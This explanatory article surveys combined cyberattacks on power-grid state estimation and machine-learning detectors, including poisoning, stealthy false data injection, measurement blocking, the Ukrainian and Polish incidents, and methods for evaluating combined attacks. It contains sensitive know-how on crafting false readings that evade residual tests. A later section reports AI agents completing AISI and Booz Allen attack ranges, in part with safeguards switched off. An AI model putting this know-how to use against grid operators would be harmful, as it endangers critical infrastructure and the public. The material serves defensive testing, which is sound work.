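Poisoning can make a later evasion easier. Suppose a false-data detector learns that a line carries an average of 50 MW at three in the morning, with a standard deviation of 2 MW, and raises an alarm for any reading more than three standard deviations from the average. An intruder can then report false readings up to 6 MW from the average without raising an alarm. Before the next retraining, the intruder adds 1.5 MW to half of the night readings and subtracts 1.5 MW from the other half. The average stays at 50 MW, but the standard deviation rises to 2.5 MW. Until the detector is retrained, the share of night readings that raise an alarm also rises, from about 0.3 to 1.2 percent, which an attentive operator might notice. After retraining, the detector accepts readings up to 7.5 MW from the average, and the intruder can repeat the process before each later retraining.

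This example is hypothetical, and the experimental evidence comes from outside the grid. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) describes an attack that optimises the poisoned model and the altered input together. In tests on standard data sets and on applications such as skin cancer screening, each method made the other considerably more effective. The attack requires access to both the training process and the live input. On a grid, such access is more plausible where the utility retrains its model on archived meter readings, because the same false reading can then be both a live input and training data.

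### Eavesdropping before false data injection

The best-known obstacle to false data injection is that the attacker needs H, but the attacker can infer much of H from the readings. In the triangle, meter C equals B minus A, apart from noise. If someone records enough snapshots and plots them in three dimensions, the points will lie close to a plane, and any change that stays within that plane passes the residual test. An eavesdropper can find the plane without a map of the grid or the properties of its lines.

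Anwar, Mahmood and Pickering (2016), in *Modelling and Performance Evaluation of Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, apply this principle to standard test grids. They also found that earlier versions fail when the recordings contain large errors from faulty devices or bad communication links, because the attacker learns the wrong plane and the false data sets off the alarm. Their method first separates those errors from the rest of the data.

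The same weakness means attack methods can interfere with each other. An attacker who disrupts communications while still recording them may spoil the recordings. Whether methods reinforce or interfere with each other can depend on their order and timing, though supporters of combined tests tend to stress the cases of reinforcement.

Eavesdropping also helps an attacker hide a cut line. In the triangle, the figure of 240 for meter B is the sum of the flows on the two lines still in service, 130 and 110, because the lines are identical. On a grid with unequal lines, the attacker also needs each line's reactance, which determines how much power flows along the line for a given difference in angle. *Moving-Target Defense Against Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Grids via Game Theory* (2020) points out that an intruder can learn the reactances by watching the flows over time. Moving-target defence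 therefore changes the reactances.

### Ukraine in 2015 and Poland in 2025

Intruders have combined methods in at least two sabotage campaigns. On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, two combined heat and power plants, and a manufacturing company.

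| Kind of action | Ukraine | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Access to the companies' networks for more than six months | Signs of intrusion at the larger plant months earlier; a week of exploration inside the smaller one |
| Direct control of equipment | Opened breakers at 27 or more substations | Stopped industrial controllers at the smaller plant |
| Cutting communications | Disabled devices that link substations to the control room | Disabled the devices that link the farms to grid operators |
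| Destroying data | Wiped workstations and servers | Wiped operator computers at some farms; security software blocked the attempt at the larger plant |
| Hindering the response | Scheduled a cut in backup power; flooded a call centre | Changed passwords and device addresses; erased logs |

The Ukrainian case is the clearer example of actions that depended on one another. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the cybersecurity training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, separates the primary attack from the supporting and amplifying ones. In the primary attack, the attackers opened the breakers through the companies' own control software. No piece of malware could have caused the outage alone, but the damage to the communication devices prevented staff from closing the breakers remotely, even if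 they recovered their workstations. An earlier SANS assessment, *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, described the attackers as able to "blind system dispatchers" while changing the state of the grid.

The flood of calls is weaker evidence. It first seemed intended to stop customers from telling the companies how far the outage had spread, in which case one method would have been hiding another. SANS and E-ISAC later judged it more likely that the attackers wanted to frustrate customers.

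The outage lasted several hours, and SANS and E-ISAC rate its effect on the national power system as low. The official US account, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, is based mainly on interviews with company staff. The investigators could not independently review the technical evidence, but many separate interviews agreed. The case shows that the attackers chose to combine attacks, but not how much the combination added, because nobody can say how long the outage would have lasted if they had only opened breakers.

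In Poland, the wind and solar farms kept generating electricity, although grid operators lost contact with them. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, the power system would have remained stable even if all the affected farms had stopped generating. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, reports that the attackers went from a wind farm into a private mobile data network that the distribution operator used to communicate with remote sites. Through that network they reached a second heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents, and shut down its steam turbine and a water treatment system.

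This was a chained attack, because the access gained at the wind farm made the later steps possible. A security test of the plant's internet connection alone could have found nothing wrong. Operators restored the plant quickly, and customers kept their heat and electricity. Because maintenance was under way, plant staff first blamed the shutdown on a contractor's mistake. Investigators needed more than three months to reconstruct the attackers' route.

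Analysts disagree about who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska named a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security firms ESET and Dragos pointed to a different group.

### A copied detector that guides false data

Neither campaign provides numbers for testing a learned model, but *HKD-ACPA* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides some from simulation. The simulated attack targets a detector that identifies which lines an attacker has cut or electrically altered. The attacker damages lines in one area of the grid, blocks the measurements from that area, and falsifies a few readings at neighbouring substations, all in the same monitoring cycle.

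Earlier attacks on such detectors mostly required either the model's internal details or the chance to query it repeatedly. This attacker has neither. Ren and colleagues assume an intruder who knows the wiring and line properties in the target area, can read local measurements, and has intercepted a record of the detector's past outputs. The attack then has three stages:

1. The attacker trains a copy of the detector to reproduce the recorded outputs from the local measurements.
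2. A second model learns to correct the remaining difference between the copy's scores and the detector's. This is necessary because the two have different inputs. The control room has lost the readings from the blocked area, while the attacker can read little beyond it.
3. A reinforcement-learning agent chooses which readings to falsify, and gradient steps on the copy determine by how much.

The attacker tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

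(average score of the damaged lines) − (average score of the intact lines)

A high score means that the copy predicts that a line is damaged, so lowering the difference hides real damage and creates false alarms elsewhere. The attack budget is the number of readings the attacker may falsify, each by up to 25 percent.

Ren and colleagues tested the attack on standard grids of 30 and 118 buses, with 8 and 24 candidate lines in the target areas. The detector combined three different neural networks. After correction, the copy's output matched the detector's on 88 percent of lines on the smaller grid and 89 percent on the larger one. The table shows the results for 1,000 test cases per grid and a limit of nine false readings. F1 combines the share of damaged lines that the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.

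| Grid | False data | F1 | Damaged lines missed | Intact lines flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-bus | None | 0.77 | 30% | 5% |
| 30-bus | Random | 0.72 | 29% | 18% |
| 30-bus | Best attack that queries the detector | 0.53 | 45% | 41% |
| 30-bus | HKD-ACPA | 0.52 | 44% | 50% |
| 118-bus | None | 0.75 | 25% | 30% |
| 118-bus | Random | 0.71 | 26% | 35% |
| 118-bus | Best attack that queries the detector | 0.66 | 31% | 40% |
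| 118-bus | HKD-ACPA | 0.63 | 33% | 42% |

The copy-based attack generally did at least as well as the attacks that could query the real detector, but on the smaller grid the difference was slight, and the querying attacks did better with 12 or 15 false readings. The more important result for a defender is that restricting queries would not have stopped the attack. Ren and colleagues suggest encrypting the detector's outputs or making them less precise, and authenticating the readings at the edge of the area that an attacker might block.

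Even without false data, the detector found every damaged line in only 258 of the 1,000 cases on the smaller grid and 408 on the larger one. In those cases, adversarial false data made it miss at least one line 74 percent of the time on the smaller grid and 46 percent on the larger one, while random false data did so about 25 percent of the time on both. A better detector might be harder to fool, or its accuracy might drop more.

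Two of the assumptions also favour the attacker. The copy has to learn how the detector responds to damaged lines. Damage is rare on a real grid, so most recorded outputs would show nothing wrong. The experiments use the linear model and report no residual test on the falsified readings. In the triangle, adding 12 MW to a reading of 50 MW, a 24 percent change, set off the alarm.

The study has a more basic gap as evidence for combined testing, because every case includes line damage and blocked measurements, and only the false data varies. Even the row marked "None" is therefore a combined attack. Ren and colleagues conclude that blocking and false data cause "compounded" damage, but to show this they would need two more sets of runs, one with false data and no blocking, and one with neither. All four combinations of blocking and false data would still have to include line damage, because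 the detector's job is to find damaged lines.

### Combined intrusions and combined attacks on models

Critics can fairly object that accounts of the Ukrainian and Polish campaigns describe combined intrusions but no adversarial attack on a learned model. In Ukraine the intruders opened breakers through the operators' own software, and in Poland they disabled the devices themselves. Someone with that much control has little need to fool a detector, and those who want tests to start from realistic access mainly ask whether any attacker would bother.

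The absence of such attacks from these accounts is only weak evidence that they do not happen, because an operator could easily mistake a fooled detector for an ordinary error, as the Polish plant did with its shutdown. But the lack of reports does not support the case for combined testing either.

Their better reply is that a combined attack can impair a model even if the intruder doesn't know the model exists. In Poland, dozens of sites stopped reporting on the same day. In Ukraine, the grid changed abruptly while the devices that should have reported the change were failing. Any learned model that relied on those readings would have had to interpret an unfamiliar grid from incomplete data. Testing a model separately on missing readings from a normal grid and on a sudden outage with complete readings would not reproduce that situation.

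This reply covers some combinations better than others. Line outages together with lost measurements have happened on real grids. Adding carefully optimised false data to these has so far been done only in research, and each added method also gives the defender another chance to detect the attack. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) notes that an attacker who must also get past bad data detection usually has to accept a weaker effect to stay hidden. A combined test that leaves out bad data detection will exaggerate the danger.

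## The case for starting from what an attacker can really do

Some researchers would first establish what an intruder could reach on a real grid, then test whatever attacks that access allows, whether one method or several. They object that many published attacks assume access an intruder is unlikely to have, or feed the model data that no grid could produce. Combining such attacks makes the problem worse, because every assumption has to hold at once. For example, the joint poisoning and evasion in *A Tale of Evil Twins* works only for someone who can alter both the training data and the live input.

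Studies often assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model. *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez Collado, 2026) surveyed 34 papers on attacks against learned models. Ten considered only this white-box attacker, and another ten also included a less informed one. Only six papers came with source code, and only one of those programs ran without repairs, so other researchers can rarely check what an attack required. Sánchez Collado also argues that altered data must stay physically plausible and obey the communication protocol. A tester should therefore alter the signals or network traffic, not just the table of numbers the model receives.

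### Readings that no grid could produce

Grid readings, unlike the pixels of a picture, have to agree with one another. In the triangle grid, the change to meter C must equal the change to B minus the change to A, or the mismatch adds to the residual. The one-step gradient-sign attack changes each reading by ε or −ε, so the change to B minus the change to A is 0, 2ε or −2ε, which never matches the change to C. If the original readings contain no noise, the attack sets off the alarm once ε passes a limit between 1.1 and 3.4 MW, depending on the signs of the changes.

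An attacker who knows H can remove the part of the change that the residual test would detect. Suppose following the gradient means raising all three readings by ε. The corrected change, scaled back to the same limit, raises B by ε and A and C by ε/2. It passes the residual test, but it increases the model's error by less because A and C move only half as far.

The same thing happens in larger systems. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, an August 2026 draft by a task force of the engineering association IEEE, compares the one-step attack on an image classifier with the same attack on a false-data detector. Stronger changes to the images quickly raised the success rate and barely altered the picture. But when the changes to grid readings were made stronger, the residual grew while the success rate stayed low, and the residual test caught the altered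 readings before the changes were strong enough to succeed often.

The full nonlinear equations restrict the attacker further. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) notes that false data built on the linear model is more likely to trigger bad data detection. *Leveraging Convex Relaxation* (2025) lists conditions that false data must meet under the full equations. The power flowing between the falsified area and the rest of the grid must stay the same, and so must the total generated and consumed inside the area. The attacker also needs substations with generators or customers around the edge of the area, because false readings of their output or demand can account for the false line flows.

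Measurements from a substation with neither generators nor customers are harder to falsify, because the power flowing in must equal the power flowing out. But a careful attacker can still meet this condition. *Designing False Data Injection attacks penetrating AC-based Bad Data Detection System* (2020) describes false data in which the active power at such a substation balanced to within about 10⁻⁸.

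Operators also know roughly how much power each area uses. In simulations on a 24-bus grid, *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack* (2015) found that avoiding a noticeable shift in demand greatly reduced the attacker's ability to overload a line, though some attacks with only a mild shift still caused overloads.

Combining methods does not always make these conditions harder to meet. In the triangle example, blocking meter C removes the only redundant reading, so the attacker can give A and B any values without affecting the residual. The objection that combining attacks makes them less realistic therefore applies more to the access an attacker needs than to the physical laws the readings must satisfy.

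### Fooling the model without spoiling the attack

An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the classifier gives the wrong answer. An attacker who feeds false data to a grid has a further goal, and changing the data to evade a detector can defeat that goal. In the triangle, the attacker moved the estimate of x₂ from 49 to 61 so that a line with a limit of 55 MW appeared overloaded. Suppose a learned detector flags a shift of 12 but accepts a shift of 5. If the attacker reduces the shift to 5, a test that counts only evasions would record a success, even though the estimate would be 54 and the control room would see no overload.

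The *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* describes a metric for this loss, Change of Attack Intensity, which compares the altered attack with the original. A value close to one means the attack has largely kept its purpose. In existing studies, attacks that evaded detection more often generally had lower values. An evasion rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how much of the original attack remained.

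### Half the voltage readings on a 39-bus grid

*Understanding Credibility of Adversarial Examples against Smart Grid* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2021) examined how much access an attacker would need to fool a voltage stability model. The model was a neural network that took one second of voltage measurements after a fault from all 39 buses of the New England test system and classified the grid as stable or unstable with 99.5 percent accuracy. The researchers tried six attacks, most of which could shift a voltage by up to 0.2, on a scale where normal voltage is 1.

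| Attack, with full knowledge of the model | Must read the live voltages first | Buses altered | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient | Yes | 20 | 45.5% |
| Iterated gradient | Yes | 20 | 57.6% |
| DeepFool, which seeks the smallest change that flips the answer | Yes | 35 | 8.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, an optimised search | Yes | 39 | 15.5% |
| Universal perturbation, one fixed change for every case | No | 25 | 50.0% |
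| Universal network, which generates changes from random numbers | No | 20 | 62.8% |

Gradient-based and universal attacks on 15 or fewer of the 39 buses never brought accuracy below 84 percent. Random noise on all 39 buses left accuracy at 99.3 percent. Song and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs to control about half the buses. Liu and colleagues' attack on state estimation usually needed a far smaller share of the readings.

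The figure of one half is a rule of thumb. The researchers always altered the same buses in the same order, and an attacker who chose the most influential ones might need fewer. But a shift of 0.2 is twice the deviation that the study accepts as normal after a fault, and a working control room might catch such large changes. The study's defences did not include bad data detection.

Song and colleagues gave more weight to an intruder's access to live readings than to knowledge of the model. An intruder can steal the model or its training data in advance, or train a substitute. But four of the six attacks calculate a separate change for each case. For these, the intruder would have to collect the full second of voltages from every bus, compute the change and send false readings to the model before the real ones arrived. Song and colleagues judge this less credible, though not impossible. An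 intruder inside the control centre might manage it, but could more easily change the model's output directly.

The two universal attacks do not require live readings, so an attacker can prepare the change beforehand. The researchers consider them as credible as stealthy false data injection, which also does not depend on the grid's current state. An attacker could insert the change through the communication links or by electromagnetic interference with the sensors, although both require considerable skill.

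The researchers then tried adversarial training, in which the developer adds attacked samples with their correct labels to the training data. After training with 1,000 samples from the iterated attack, the model lost at most 3.6 percentage points of accuracy to the universal attacks, even when the attacker knew the retrained model. DeepFool still defeated the retrained model, so the defence passes only if the tester does not consider DeepFool a realistic threat.

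### An insider against an intrusion detector

Utilities can also use learned models to detect intruders on their networks. In *Penetrating the Power Grid*, Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek criticise earlier attacks on such detectors for ignoring the rules that network traffic must follow, letting the attacker change any number of inputs, and assuming full access to the model. Their attacker is an insider with administrator rights who knows which inputs the detector uses but not its algorithm. The insider captures data from the network, trains substitute models on it, and then attacks the real detector with altered samples that fool the substitutes.

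The data came from a laboratory power system with two generators and four relays that control breakers. The researchers gave half of the data to the defender and half to the attacker. They tested three common detectors against the one-step attack and against JSMA, which changes only the most influential inputs.

| Detector | Accuracy without attack | One-step, ε = 0.001 | One-step, ε = 0.05 | One-step, ε = 0.45 | JSMA |
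|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 94.64% | 92.36% | 88.04% | 72.03% | 70.90% |
| Random forest | 84.73% | 82.67% | 78.43% | 68.02% | 64.16% |
| Naive Bayes | 57.42% | 55.32% | 52.89% | 32.05% | 29.34% |

The attacks carried over to all three detectors, which supports the assumption that an insider does not need to know the algorithm. But the largest drops in accuracy required large changes. At ε = 0.05, accuracy fell by only 5 to 7 percentage points, and Mutua and colleagues acknowledge that larger changes are easier to notice. Naive Bayes was little better than guessing before the attack, so the results for the other two detectors are more useful.

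The paper sets realistic limits on the attacker's knowledge, but its data are less realistic. It describes a detector that inspects summaries of network traffic, yet 116 of the data set's 128 inputs are phasor measurements, and the other 12 come from control-room logs. The one-step attack shifts inputs by the same amount without regard to how they depend on one another. The paper reports no check that the altered voltages, currents and impedances are still consistent with one another, so it does not establish that the altered data could occur on a grid.

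### Three steps and one foothold

Suppose an intruder has to enter a utility's office network, cross into its control network and falsify readings there. The three steps have probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. If they are independent, the chance that all three succeed is

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06

or 6 percent. A tester could reasonably give such an attack low priority. But the steps of an intrusion are seldom independent, and the general formula is

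P(all three) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two)

If the office network holds an administrator's password that also works in the control network, the second step might succeed 90 percent of the time and the third 80 percent. The chance of completing the chain is then 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216, or about 22 percent. It cannot exceed 30 percent in this example, because that is the intruder's chance of getting into the office network in the first place.

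Repeated attempts also raise an intruder's chance of success. With the original probabilities, an intruder who starts over after each failure has a 17 percent chance of succeeding within three attempts. One who keeps each foothold and can try each step three times has a 45 percent chance. If every try also carries a 10 percent risk that staff will notice and stop the intruder, that chance falls to 27 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an estimate of realistic access has to account for how much an intruder must redo after a failure and how likely staff are to notice.

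### AI agents on office networks

An AI agent, in which a language model plans and carries out a task with software tools, can reduce the expertise an attacker needs and make repeated attempts easier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In results published in May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a corporate range called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. The attack had 32 steps, but the network was small and undefended, and the agent began with access to it. *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, an earlier report in *Computing*, cites AISI's estimate that such work would take human professionals days.

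A harder range, "Zero Energy", followed in December, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Despite its name, it represents the office network of a commercial research company and contains no grid equipment. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

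At those prices, an intruder could afford many attempts. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A configuration error also let the agents reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes a national cyber security official who cautioned that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. In the three-step example, a security team makes the difference between 45 and 27 percent, and a good team would make a larger difference.

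The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless regards the results as a minimum. The institute had warned in July that a test with a small computing budget can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A threat model that includes AI agents should therefore state how much computing the attacker can buy.

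### AI agents on industrial-control networks

Access to an office network does not give an intruder control of a substation. AISI's industrial-control range, "Cooling Tower", has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but Mythos Preview completed it in only 3 of 10 attempts. If all the steps within a range were independent and equally hard, the model's success rate per step would be about 98 percent on the longer corporate range and 84 percent on the industrial one. The steps vary in difficulty, so this comparison is rough, but the industrial range was clearly not easier for having fewer steps.

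Progress has been quick here too. Shortly before those results, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that no model had completed Cooling Tower.

The consultancy Booz Allen tested two unnamed AI models on real industrial equipment arranged as a small factory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models met all eight objectives, and that in one run a model went from the outer network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. One SCADA gateway already had authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had found. From that gateway, the model could have sent commands to the equipment and falsified the operators' screens.

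Multiplying separate probabilities would mislead a tester most in a case like this, where damaging equipment and hiding the damage required the same access. On a grid, an attacker with access to a similar gateway could mount a combined attack almost as easily as either method alone.

The Booz Allen test is limited as evidence about grids because it involved a factory rather than a transmission network, and because the company sells cybersecurity services. The models also had to wait for human approval before exploiting a weakness or moving equipment, as InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) explains. Firewalls, network separation and local control settings delayed the models or blocked some actions, but the models often found another route.

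Planning an attack is also easier than carrying one out. The security firm Frenos asked ten AI models for plans to attack water and power systems, and the best three produced workable ones about 90 percent of the time. But Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* notes that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have, much as critics say researchers do. In a real intrusion that the security firm Dragos reported in May, the attacker used AI to map Mexican government networks and identify a water-sector system. Help Net Security reports no evidence that the attacker reached the controls.

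None of these tests involved fooling a learned grid model or falsifying readings so that they passed the residual test. They do suggest that access is becoming easier, though the evidence is clearer for office networks than for industrial ones. Testers should therefore review their assumptions about access regularly. Song and colleagues discounted attacks that need live readings because of the skill and resources they require, but AI agents may reduce both. Easier access does not change the grid's physics, although it may let an intruder disable the residual test.

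## Do combined attacks do more damage than the strongest single attack?

Easier access lets an intruder try more methods, but a tester needs to combine them only if the combination does more damage than the strongest method alone. For conventional bad data detection, there is fairly good evidence that blocking some readings makes false data easier to inject and harder to detect. The evidence for learned models is much weaker, because researchers usually leave out one of the tests needed for the comparison or give the combined attack more resources than the single ones.

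### Four tests and two formulas

Suppose a learned detector looks for disconnected lines, and an attacker can alter readings (method A) or block them (method B). The tester runs the detector on a set of line outages four times: with no attack, with A, with B and with both. Each time, the tester records the miss rate m, the share of outages that the detector fails to report. The figures here are invented:

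| | No readings blocked | Readings blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No readings altered | 5% | 15% |
| Readings altered | 20% | 48% |

The gain over the strongest single attack is

gain = m(both) − max(m(A), m(B)) = 48 − 20 = 28 percentage points

The interaction is

interaction = m(both) − m(A) − m(B) + m(none) = 48 − 20 − 15 + 5 = 18 percentage points

Altering readings adds 15 percentage points to the normal miss rate of 5 percent, and blocking them adds 10. If the two effects only added up, the combined attack would raise the miss rate to 30 percent. The actual rate is 48 percent, so the other 18 points come from the interaction between the two attacks.

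Both formulas can also be used outside power grids. *AutoCF* (2026), a paper on simulating floods with several causes, uses the same interaction formula and measures the gain as how much deeper the water is than with the worst single cause. Three causes, or three methods of attack, require eight tests instead of the four needed for two.

The gain and the interaction can point in different directions. If the single attacks stay at 20 and 15 percent, the result depends on the combined miss rate:

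| Miss rate under both | Gain | Interaction | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 28 | 18 | The methods reinforce each other |
| 30% | 10 | 0 | The effects add up |
| 24% | 4 | −6 | The effects overlap, but the combination is still worse than either method |
| 12% | −8 | −18 | The methods interfere with each other |

Testers need the gain to judge whether single-attack tests understate the danger. The interaction is more useful to an engineer choosing a repair, because when it is large, fixing either weakness would remove much of the damage. The negative gain in the last row only shows that the tester forced the attacker to use both methods, since a real attacker would drop the less useful one.

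Interaction is also misleading when the single attacks are strong. If A alone caused a miss rate of 70 percent and B alone 60 percent, adding their effects would predict an impossible 125 percent. If the combined attack hid every outage, the gain over the stronger single attack would be 30 points, but the interaction would be −25 points.

The outcome must be something we can measure in all four tests, such as line outages or alarms. A miss rate for injected data would not work, because some of the tests involve no injection.

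### Keeping the total budget equal

Suppose the attacker may interfere with ten readings. For a fair comparison, the tester alters ten readings in one test, blocks ten in another, and alters five and blocks five in the combined test. If the combined attack could alter ten readings and block ten others, it might do more damage only because it interfered with twice as many.

Under this split, each single attack uses its method at twice the strength it has in the combination, so the interaction formula may subtract too much. Altering ten well-chosen readings should do at least as much damage as altering five, because an attacker can always leave part of a budget unused. The 18 points are therefore a minimum for the interaction between five altered and five blocked readings. To measure it exactly, the tester needs two more runs, one with each method alone at half strength. If altering five readings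 gave a miss rate of 12 percent and blocking five gave 10 percent, the interaction would be 48 − 12 − 10 + 5 = 31 points.

The number of trials also matters because each formula combines the random errors of several tests. With 1,000 separately sampled outages per test, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about 4 points for the gain of 28 and 5 points for the interaction of 18. With 100 outages per test, the margins grow to about 13 and 15 points, and the interaction is barely distinguishable from zero. Using the same outages in every test usually narrows the margins.

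### The price of hiding one false reading

In their 2017 study of combined attacks on state estimation, Pan and colleagues fixed the damage and looked for the attack that needed the fewest resources, rather than fixing the resources and measuring the damage. The attacker has to change one chosen reading by a set amount without affecting the residual test. Each falsified reading takes C_I units of the attacker's resources, and each blocked reading takes C_A of the same units.

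When blocking a reading takes as much effort as falsifying it, the option to block doesn't make the attack any easier. The attacker must falsify or block every reading that would contradict the false one, and the smallest set of such readings is the same either way. In the triangle grid from earlier, adding 12 MW to meter A's reading conflicts with meters B and C. The attacker can resolve this by subtracting 12 MW from C's reading or by blocking it, and both options require interfering with two meters, A and C.

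If blocking is cheaper, the best attack falsifies only the chosen reading and blocks the rest of the set. For a set of β readings, the cost is

cost = C_I + (β − 1) × C_A

Pan and colleagues calculated attack costs for a standard 14-bus grid. One target required interference with 11 readings. Falsifying all 11, at a cost of 1 each, cost 11. When blocking a reading cost half as much as falsifying it, a combined attack that falsified one reading and blocked the other ten cost 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6. If blocking cost a tenth as much as falsifying, the same formula gives a total of 2.

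Two related papers reached similar results. In *Combined Data Integrity and Availability Attacks on State Estimation*, Pan, Herdeiro Teixeira and colleagues (2016) found that a combined attack takes the same resources as falsifying data alone if blocking a reading takes as many resources as falsifying it, and fewer if blocking takes fewer. They added that combined attacks would get around defences that protect only the integrity of data. Authentication, for example, can prove that a reading is genuine but can't stop an attacker from blocking it. In *A Hybrid Cyber Attack Model for Cyber-Physical Power Systems*, Tu, Xia and colleagues (2020) varied the ratio of the resources needed for blocking and falsifying, and also found that a combined attack could achieve the same goal with fewer resources.

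None of this shows how much effort each attack takes on a real grid. Blocking readings is probably easier than changing them on many communication links, but an intruder who already controls the computer that collects the readings can change or delete them equally easily.

### When the attacker's map of the grid is wrong

The calculation of the resources an attack requires assumes that the attacker knows H, the matrix that relates the grid's state to its readings. Pan and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows how the lines are connected but whose values for their electrical properties are off by up to 20 percent. In that case, the combined attack has an advantage even when the attacks require equal resources.

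The triangle shows why. The true readings were 50, 80 and 33 MW, and the residual test raises an alarm above 1.96. An attacker who adds 12 to meter A should subtract 12 from meter C, but one who underestimates the effect on C by 20 percent subtracts only 9.6:

| Attack | Readings A, B, C | Length of residual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct false data | 62, 80, 21 | 1.73 | No |
| False data with a 20% error | 62, 80, 23.4 | 3.12 | Yes |
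| Meter A falsified, meter C blocked | 62, 80, – | 0 | No |

The attacker who blocks C does not need to know what C should read, and so has one fewer false value to get wrong. An error in the other direction would not have caused an alarm in this snapshot, because the meters' random errors would have partly hidden it. On average, though, errors in the attacker's model make detection more likely.

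On the 14-bus grid, Pan and colleagues had the attacker target the same 11 readings each time, but varied how many it falsified and how many it blocked. They calculated the theoretical probability of an alarm, then checked it for two of the attacks by simulating 1,000 sets of noisy readings at each of 200 sizes of false value. The probability was highest when the attacker falsified all 11 readings, and it fell as the attacker blocked more of them. When the attacker falsified one reading and blocked the other ten, the probability was no higher than the normal false-alarm rate.

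The combined attacks distorted the estimated demand about as much as false data alone, and the version with ten blocked readings distorted it more. Blocking alone would have introduced no false value. For an attacker with an imperfect map, combining false data with blocking is therefore an improvement on the strongest single attack that uses the same number of readings. However, the experiment used the linear model and the residual test, and did not include a learned detector.

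### What the control room does with missing readings

Pan and colleagues assume that the control room drops the missing readings and computes the state from the rest. This is common practice as long as enough readings remain, but it helps the attacker, because the estimator can no longer check the false value against the readings that would have exposed it.

A control room can instead fill each gap with a forecast or an earlier value. Suppose it replaces meter C in the triangle with a forecast of 33 MW, which has a standard error of 5 MW, compared with 1 MW for a real meter. By the wiring, B should equal A plus C, but the readings now differ by 62 + 33 − 80 = 15 MW. The residual test divides that mismatch by its expected size:

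15 / √(1² + 1² + 5²) = 2.9

This is above 1.96, so the control room would detect the attack. With a forecast error of 10 MW, the result would be 1.5 and the attack would go undetected. The advantage of blocking measurements therefore depends partly on how well the operator can predict the missing values.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the attack causes more missing readings than normal and that network security tools might notice the blocking. A test that checks only the residual detects neither sign. Readings can also go missing without an attack, so an operator who treats every gap as an attack will respond to many false alarms.

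### A learned detector with a fifth of its readings missing

*A Deep Learning based Detection Method for Combined Integrity-Availability Cyber Attacks* comes closest to a four-part test of a learned detector. Xu and Teng used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal readings. The detector raises an alarm when the network reproduces new readings poorly. It takes six successive snapshots of a 118-bus grid as input, and they trained it with some readings removed at random so that it can handle gaps.

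The false data in their experiments always satisfies the residual test. With a shift of 5 percent in one estimated phase angle, the share of snapshots that set off an alarm was:

| | All readings available | 20% of readings blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Normal data | About 5% | About 5% |
| False data | 88.0% | 79.9% |

Blocking alone left the alarm rate almost unchanged, so the 8-point drop under false data comes entirely from the interaction between the two attacks. The alarm rate of a similar detector that had not trained with missing readings fell much further, from 90.2 to 67.0 percent.

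But the combined attack affected far more readings than false data alone. Blocking 20 percent of the grid's 304 readings removes about 61, while false data aimed at one phase angle changes between 3 and 22. An attacker could also hide more simply by making the false shift smaller. Reducing it from 5 to 3 percent, with no readings blocked, lowered detection to 81.4 percent, nearly as far as blocking 61 readings did. The smaller shift would do less harm, but an intruder might well prefer it.

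The choice of readings to block matters as much as the number. For one target, the attacker blocked about 15 readings and shifted the phase angle by 10 percent. The detector caught 94.6 percent of the attacks when the blocked readings were random, but 77.3 percent when they were the ones most closely connected to the false data. Blocking random readings is therefore a weak test of a combined attack, just as adding random noise is a weak test of evasion.

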